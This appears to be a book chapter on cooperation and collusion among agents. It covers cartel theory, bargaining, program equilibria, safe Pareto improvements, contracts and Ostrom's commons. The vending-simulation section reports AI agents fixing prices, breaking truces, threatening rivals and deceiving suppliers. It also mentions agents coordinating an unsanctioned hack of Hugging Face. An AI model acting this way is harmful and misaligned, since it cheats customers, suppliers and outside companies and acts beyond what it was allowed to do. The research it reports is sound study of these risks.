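In theory, larger cartels are harder to sustain. Suppose n firms sell identical products and share a monopoly profit of M each period. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes nearly all of M once, and a permanent price war then leaves every firm with no profit. The earlier formula gives a minimum discount factor of (M − M/n)/M, or 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three, 0.75 for four and 0.8 for five.

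The results for four and five agents fit this prediction, but prices rose more with three agents than with two, possibly because a third competitor lowers the competitive price and so leaves more room for prices to rise above it. However, three agents took much longer than two to settle on a high price.

Mixing language models with Q-learners prevented lasting collusion. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the Q-learners couldn't interpret the prices the language models used to signal cooperation. Different-sized versions of the same model still colluded, because the larger one set a high price and the smaller one followed. Fish and colleagues also found that prices stayed high when the competing agents differed. Differences between sellers may therefore protect customers only when the agents work in fundamentally different ways. In real markets, pricing algorithms were found to raise profit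 margins only when all the local competitors used them (Assad and colleagues, 2024, cited by Keppo and colleagues).

Keppo and colleagues didn't force price cuts, so they can't say how much of the fall from 36 to 3 per cent came from the failure of an enforced cartel. But short-sighted agents charged competitive prices while patient ones charged more, which suggests the agents were responding to their goals and not just repeating a habit.

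Garra tested three remedies. A warning in the prompt lowered prices only part of the way to the competitive level. (Keppo and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion.) Expected damages, which reduced an agent's profit in proportion to the harm from overcharging, brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding a third seller that set prices at random had the largest effect, pushing prices below the competitive benchmark for a market with such a seller.

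The worked example shows how damages can change a cartel's price. At $8, each firm overcharges its customers by $12 a round, or $2 on each of 6 units. If a court would make it pay three times that amount, a one-in-nine chance of getting caught costs the firm $4 on average, which equals its gain from the cartel. But the firms could still gain by colluding at $7, where each would earn about 67 cents more than under competition, after expected damages.

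### Cartels among vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, has studied collusion in a richer setting. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, finding suppliers, setting prices and answering customers' complaints. Its score is the money it has at the end. In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can exchange emails, goods and money.

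In July 2026 the Arena contestants were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Each knew its competitors were AI agents but not which models. Inc. Russia reports that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for a drink that cost $1.50 wholesale. Once the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14. Opus sold no water overnight, and the next day it also cut its price to $2.14. Sol then complained to the simulation's management that Opus had broken the agreement and asked for a penalty. The management accepted complaints but never acted on them.

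Opus could do little to deter such a small cut by matching it. Suppose customers always buy the cheapest drink, and three sellers each sell one bottle a day at $2.15, making a profit of 65 cents. If one seller charges $2.14 for a day, it sells all three bottles and makes $1.92, a gain of $1.27. If the others then match its price, it makes 64 cents a day, one cent less than before, so it would take 127 days to lose what it gained. Responding with a bigger cut would have been a stronger deterrent, but it would have reduced the other sellers' profits too.

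Opus proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena runs. Andon Labs counted 11 truces that Opus broke, compared with 2 for Sol and 1 for Kimi. Opus also offered competitors discounted wholesale goods if they charged retail prices that suited it, and threatened a price war if they refused.

According to TechFeed, Opus narrowly lost to Sol in the Arena despite this behaviour. The results were about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus and $3,200 for Kimi. Some news reports suggest that the behaviour made Opus the winner. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both treat its balance of $11,182 as the result of a competition, but Andon Labs' own leaderboard lists that figure as Opus's average when running a machine alone.

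In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the next set of models reached high scores without colluding, and GPT-6 Sol won three of four Arena games. But all three models deceived suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | About $7,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | About $7,000 |
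| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

These results don't establish whether forming or breaking cartels is profitable, because the models also differ in how well they buy stock, bargain and set prices. The same problem affects an earlier comparison. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels than earlier Opus models and avoided their deceptive tactics, but also earned less. Andon Labs attributes the poor result mostly to bad management. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, accepted prices about twice as high, often left its machine nearly empty and charged more than its competitors even after sales had stopped. It might have done just as badly if it had formed a few more cartels. Andon Labs also found that GPT-5.5 beat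 Opus 4.7 in the Arena without deceiving anyone, according to a summary by Distill Intelligence.

Opus 4.8 sometimes colluded knowingly. In one run it considered whether it might be reported for price-fixing, decided that the simulation allowed price-fixing, and raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent. It also threatened competitors with a price war if they didn't restore the agreed prices. When it refused to collude, the reason seemed to be the risk of a penalty rather than harm to customers.

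Some models form cartels more often than others. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8. The models often recognized that they were in a simulation, and Opus 4.8 sometimes used this to justify colluding, so they might behave differently with real customers.

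Agents have also cooperated without permission outside a simulation, at the expense of a real company. Over several days in July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

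## Dividing the gains and holding to the bargain

The sellers in the vending simulation kept breaking their truces because nothing bound them. That was good for their customers, but agreements that harm nobody can fail for the same reason. Parties can also fail to reach an agreement at all, because they can't settle on how to divide the gain or because each hides what the deal is worth to it. Self-interested learners sometimes cooperate without any added mechanism, but only under particular conditions. Otherwise they need a way to make promises that others can check and somebody will enforce.

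### Splitting the gain

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash proposed a rule for dividing a gain. The parties choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over the baseline,

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are their payoffs under the agreement, and d₁ and d₂ are what they get if the talks fail. He proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The outcome must be Pareto efficient, and parties in identical positions must get the same. The units in which a party measures its payoff must make no difference, and neither must removing options that the parties wouldn't have chosen.

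Suppose Row and Column can share 100 if they agree, and each values money in proportion to the amount. If both get nothing without a deal, the product of their gains is largest when each gets 50. If Row would get 40 without a deal and Column would get 10, the deal creates a gain of 50. They split that gain evenly, so Row ends up with 65 and Column with 35. In general, Row gets 50 plus half the difference between what Row and Column would each get without a deal.

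Row therefore benefits from anything that would hurt Column more than Row if the talks failed. Suppose both baselines are 20, and Row can ensure that a breakdown would leave Row with 10 and Column with nothing. Row's share rises from 50 to 55, although the threat produces nothing and would make both worse off if Row carried it out. Column has the same incentive, so both may spend money on threats. As in Fearon's model of war, the peaceful terms depend on what each side could do to the other.

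The rule also assumes that the parties agree on the baseline. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses the game of Chicken to show how this assumption can fail. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3, and if both dare, each loses 9. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver 3 on average. But if each is confident that the other will swerve, each expects to get 5 by daring and will reject the coin toss. A driver who isn't confident also has a reason to pretend to be.

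### What each side keeps to itself

Private information can block a deal even when both sides bargain as well as possible. Suppose a painting is worth c to its owner and v to a buyer. Each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each person knows only their own. If v is larger than c, a sale creates a gain of v − c. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure can secure every such sale if both parties take part voluntarily, both act in their own interest and no outsider adds money. The theorem holds for any independent, continuously distributed values whose ranges overlap.

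A buyer can lower the price by understating what the painting is worth to her. To make her honest, a procedure has to charge her a price that doesn't depend on her report. It could charge her c and pay the seller v, and then neither would gain by lying. But it would pay out v − c more than it took in on every sale. The shortfall averages 1/6 over all meetings between such buyers and sellers, equal to the whole gain from trade.

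Without a subsidy, the best procedure lets the buyer and seller trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. A gap of g has a probability density of 1 − g, so the average gain is the integral of g(1 − g) from 1/4 to 1, or 9/64. Trading at every opportunity would yield 1/6, so they capture 27/32 of the possible gain, or about 84 per cent. They miss 7/16 of the worthwhile sales, all of them those with the smallest gains.

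*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) describes a simple procedure that does this well. The buyer and seller each write down a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4, where v and c are what the item is worth to the buyer and the seller. If the painting is worth 0.7 to the buyer and 0.5 to the seller, the buyer bids 0.55, the seller asks 0.58 and they don't trade, though both would have gained at a price of 0.6. Offering every pair a fixed price of 0.5 would capture three quarters of the possible gain without any bargaining.

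Better bargainers wouldn't close the gap, because the theorem already assumes that both parties are perfectly rational. It would help if the buyer could prove what the painting is worth to her. Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994) showed in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* that the loss also shrinks quickly as more buyers and sellers join the market. Rivalry among traders can therefore realise gains that two parties bargaining alone would miss.

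### Agents that read each other's code

Software agents may be able to prove how they will behave, which people usually can't. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe the standard device for a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. Each player submits an instruction to cooperate if the other player's instruction is identical, and to defect otherwise. With the standard payoffs, two players who do this get 3 each. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. Moshe Tennenholtz named this a program equilibrium in 2004. As with the folk theorem, program equilibria can support many arrangements, including lopsided ones.

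Comparing texts is fragile, because a program that behaves identically but has one extra line fails the test. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes attempts at alternatives. Programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other will cooperate have worked only in a purpose-built logical language. In an open tournament in 2013, the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and moved at random. If two programs simulate each other, neither ever finishes. One solution is to cooperate 5 per cent of the time, and otherwise simulate the opponent and copy its move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average, and both cooperate.

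Glass replaced the code with plain English. It paired nine written strategies with one another and with themselves. In each round one strategy, the dictator, read the other's text and either shared 60 units equally or kept them all. Claude Opus 4.6 decided what each text implied. The value of the units grew roughly with the logarithm of their number, so the recipient gained about five times as much from a share as the dictator lost by giving it. The table gives six of the nine results.

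| Strategy | Whom it shares with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Anyone who would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperators, unless they are too generous | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Anyone who would share with an unconditional cooperator | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | Those who follow norms of reciprocity | 56.3 |
| Generous | Everyone | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Nobody | 40.4 |

Conditional cooperation did best, but a selectively exploitative strategy came a close second, taking everything from four strategies that shared with it. Universal selfishness also remained a Nash equilibrium, because no strategy gains anything from opponents who never share. When two Mirrors meet, each shares if the other does, so mutual sharing and mutual taking are equally consistent with their rules. The language model judging the games chose sharing. Two other models matched at least 96 per cent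 of its decisions, but a judge less inclined towards sharing could have chosen taking.

The result also depends on every strategy being the recipient half the time. With the payoffs Glass used, if an agent has to share in order to receive, sharing is worthwhile only if it expects to be the recipient at least a sixth of the time. An agent that was always the dictator would do best by taking everything, however well others could read its intentions.

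### Making conflict cheaper

Matching programs work when both players know which outcome they want to secure. Oesterheld and Conitzer's main proposal is for cases where they don't know this, because each wants the other to give way.

Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each leaves the decision to a delegate, who can demand the desert or refrain, and can come with or without an army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, gaining 5 while the victim loses 5. Bringing an army is better whatever the other side does, so both delegates will bring one. It is hard to predict whether they will then demand the desert.

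| Delegates' choices | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs without armies | Payoffs the delegates are told to pursue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The countries tell their delegates to come without armies but to treat a clash of demands as if it were a war. They could do this by tying the delegates' pay to the last column. The delegates then face the same payoffs as they would with armies, so they should make the same choices. The outcome changes only if they would have fought, in which case each country gets 1 instead of −3. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement, because the countries can be sure that neither will lose by it without predicting what the delegates will do. If each delegate would have demanded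 the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

The pretended loss is essential. If the delegates came without armies and pursued the real payoffs, each would do better by demanding, no matter what the other did, so both would demand and each country would get 1. A country that had expected to win the desert and get 2 would reject that arrangement.

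The guarantee depends on several conditions. Delegates must ignore options that are worse whatever the other side does, and they must play games with the same structure in the same way. The instructions must be public and binding, and each country's must take effect only if the other country issues matching ones. Otherwise, a country could send its army against an unarmed delegate. In the journal version, Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that the delegates have no conflicting interests of their own. A delegate who privately dreads war would make demands more freely once a clash was harmless. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks for safe improvements that need only commitments the other side can verify afterwards.

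The countries also have to choose their delegates before they agree on the instructions. Suppose Bobbesia's delegate demands the desert a quarter of the time. With armies, Aliceland averages 0.75 whether its own delegate demands or refrains. Under the new instructions, Aliceland would get 1.75 if it replaced its delegate with one who always demands. Bobbesia would then get 0.25, less than it got under the threat of war.

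Many games have no safe improvement of the original kind. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine moves per player, and found a safe improvement of this kind in only 6.4 per cent. The figure rose to 46.3 per cent when players could choose between abstract tokens and a contract turned each pair of tokens into real actions and payments.

Players can do better still by selling their risk to an outsider. The two drivers in Chicken could write down "dare" or "swerve" instead of driving, then carry out a harmless outcome worth 6 in total. If both wrote "dare", they would pay the outsider 24 between them, leaving each with the same loss of 9 as in a crash. The outsider buys the right to this payment in advance. If each driver would dare a sixth of the time, both would write "dare" one time in 36, so the right is worth 24/36, or two-thirds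 of a point, which the drivers share. Nobody crashes, and the drivers have the same reasons as before to dare or swerve. This works in nearly any game in which the total payoff can vary, if an outsider is willing to bet.

### Choosing among improvements

When several safe improvements exist, the players may disagree about which to adopt, which renews their original conflict. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution for programs that can read each other's code.

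In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their owners. One slot gives the owners payoffs of 3 and 1, another gives them 1 and 3, and a third gives them 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, nobody meets and both owners get nothing. If the assistants are programs that can renegotiate, each first works out what both would do by default. If the result is wasteful, it looks for an outcome both owners prefer. But if the programs must name exactly the same alternative, they can fail to agree on that too. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program's code. A rule then picks an efficient outcome from those in both sets.

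They prove that a player loses nothing, in expectation, by accepting enough outcomes to guarantee each side at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. For the two owners, this minimum is 1 each, so at worst they meet in the third slot. The proof assumes players are certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate or for adding these outcomes to their set.

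The minimum can be very low. When Row and Column divide 100, giving everything to one of them is efficient, so each is guaranteed only zero. That would protect them from a war that left both below zero, but not from both getting nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the minimum can't be raised in general, because players with certain beliefs about each other will get no more than that. According to Sauerberg and Oesterheld, adding payments between the players makes it harder to choose among improvements, because they can then haggle over every gain.

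Safe improvements also preserve whatever inequality the conflict would have produced. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties who replace a war over territory with a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning as the war would have. The lottery saves lives, but a party with a 95 per cent chance of winning the war still has a 95 per cent chance of getting the territory.

### Contracts and fines among learners

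All these devices rely on binding agreements. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) let reinforcement learners make binding contracts. Before a game, one agent proposes a rule for moving rewards between the agents depending on what they do. If everyone accepts, the system applies the rule automatically.

With the standard payoffs, a contract could make a sole defector pay the cooperator 2.5. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 2.5 instead of 5, and cooperating with a defector yields 2.5 instead of 0, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Haupt and colleagues prove that if the agents can observe everything and can write sufficiently detailed contracts, every equilibrium in which all threats are credible has the highest possible joint welfare. This rules out the bad outcomes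 that the folk theorem allows alongside good ones, but it doesn't guarantee a fair division. If Row writes the contract, it can include a fee of nearly 2 that Column pays Row for taking part. Column accepts because she still gets slightly more than the 1 she would get without a contract, while Row gets almost 5.

Agents without contracts can fine one another, but fining takes effort or money, so each would rather leave it to somebody else. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, designed learners that fine others according to how harmful their actions are, and fine less often when fines aren't working. In one test, a five-agent public goods game, each unit contributed returned 0.6 to its contributor, who lost the other 0.4. If each of the other four agents fines a free-rider more than 0.1, the free-rider would do better by contributing.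 In simulations, groups cooperated fully when fines were at least 0.3, even if the punisher lost 1.4 by imposing a full fine. With fines of 0.2, they cooperated fully only if the punisher lost 0.4 or less.

In a coin-collecting game, Tang and colleagues' agents depended most on being able to identify offenders. Their joint reward fell from 24.6 to almost nothing when the researchers removed the part that recognises harmful actions. Removing the rule that makes fines less frequent made almost no difference to joint reward, but that measure leaves out the reward agents lose by fining, which the rule was meant to reduce. The agents also couldn't decline to punish, because the researchers had built the formula for fines into them. The experiment therefore shows that punishment can sustain cooperation, but not that selfish agents would choose to give up reward to punish.

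Fines also have to scale with the payoffs. Under the standard payoffs, exploiting a cooperator brings an extra 2, so a fine of 3 deters defection. If every payoff were ten times as large, the extra would be 20 and a fine of 3 would be too small. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, avoid fixed amounts by having agents exchange the differences between their rewards. Suppose Row gets 5 by exploiting Column, who has averaged 0. Row reports its 5, and Column replies with the difference of −5. Row then subtracts 5 from the reward it learns from, and Column adds 5 to its own. Exploitation no longer benefits Row, whatever the scale of the payoffs.

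Altmann and colleagues show that this makes cooperation the better choice in any prisoner's dilemma, but they don't guarantee that learners will end up cooperating. The scheme also relies on the exploiter to report its own success. A selfish agent that could stay silent would keep the 5, for the same reason that a buyer understates what a painting is worth to her.

### Commons governed by their users

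People have run schemes of this kind for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems whose users made and enforced their own rules, and others whose users failed. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule recorded in 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. Neighbours could check by counting his cows. Where farmers take turns drawing water from a canal, the farmer next in line has a strong reason to watch the one before, so monitoring takes little extra effort.

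Ostrom found eight features that the lasting arrangements tended to share. It was clear who could use the resource, and the rules suited local conditions. Most users could help change those rules. The monitors were users themselves or answered to them, and penalties started small and grew with repeated offences. Users could settle disputes with little effort or expense, governments respected their right to organise, and larger systems were built up in layers from smaller ones. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 later studies in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* and found these principles well supported.

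Laboratory experiments suggest that fines work best when the people sharing a resource have chosen them. In *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Gardner had groups share a resource that each member was tempted to overuse. With large stakes, groups that could neither talk nor fine captured about 21 per cent of the possible gain. Groups that could fine but not talk ended up with even less after paying the fines and the cost of imposing them. Groups that talked once and then chose their own system of fines captured about 90 per cent.

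These results may not carry over to agents that deal with strangers, because the farmers and fishers Ostrom studied could see one another and most expected to stay for life. Clear limits on who may use a pasture also keep other people out, so even a well-run commons can benefit its members while harming outsiders.

### Enforcement and command

An enforced agreement resembles a hierarchy, because somebody can penalize a party who no longer wants to comply. The boss who fines defectors 3 and the contract that makes a defector pay the victim 2.5 both lead two selfish players to cooperate. They differ in who chose the rule and who can change it. The players accepted the contract, but the boss can raise the fine without their agreement and keep the money.

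Rules imposed from above can protect people whom the parties to a bargain would ignore. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, trained small language models with penalties for colluding, harming others and being open to exploitation. The models behaved more safely by the researchers' measure in four of five games. Two sellers would have no reason to agree to be fined for fixing prices, so such a penalty has to come from someone with authority over them, such as a developer or a court.

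But anyone powerful enough to enforce an agreement can also demand a share of the gains, like the planner who kept most of what the two prisoners gained by staying silent. The villagers Ostrom studied limited this danger by monitoring the agreement themselves or hiring guards they could dismiss.

Software that applies a contract automatically has no discretion to abuse. But as Williamson argued about firms, every complex contract is incomplete, so someone eventually has to decide what it means in a situation nobody foresaw. If the parties decide together, or can replace whoever decides for them, they keep a say over the terms and the arrangement is still cooperative. If the enforcer can rewrite the terms without their consent and they can't leave, they are under its command, even if they all agreed to the original contract.
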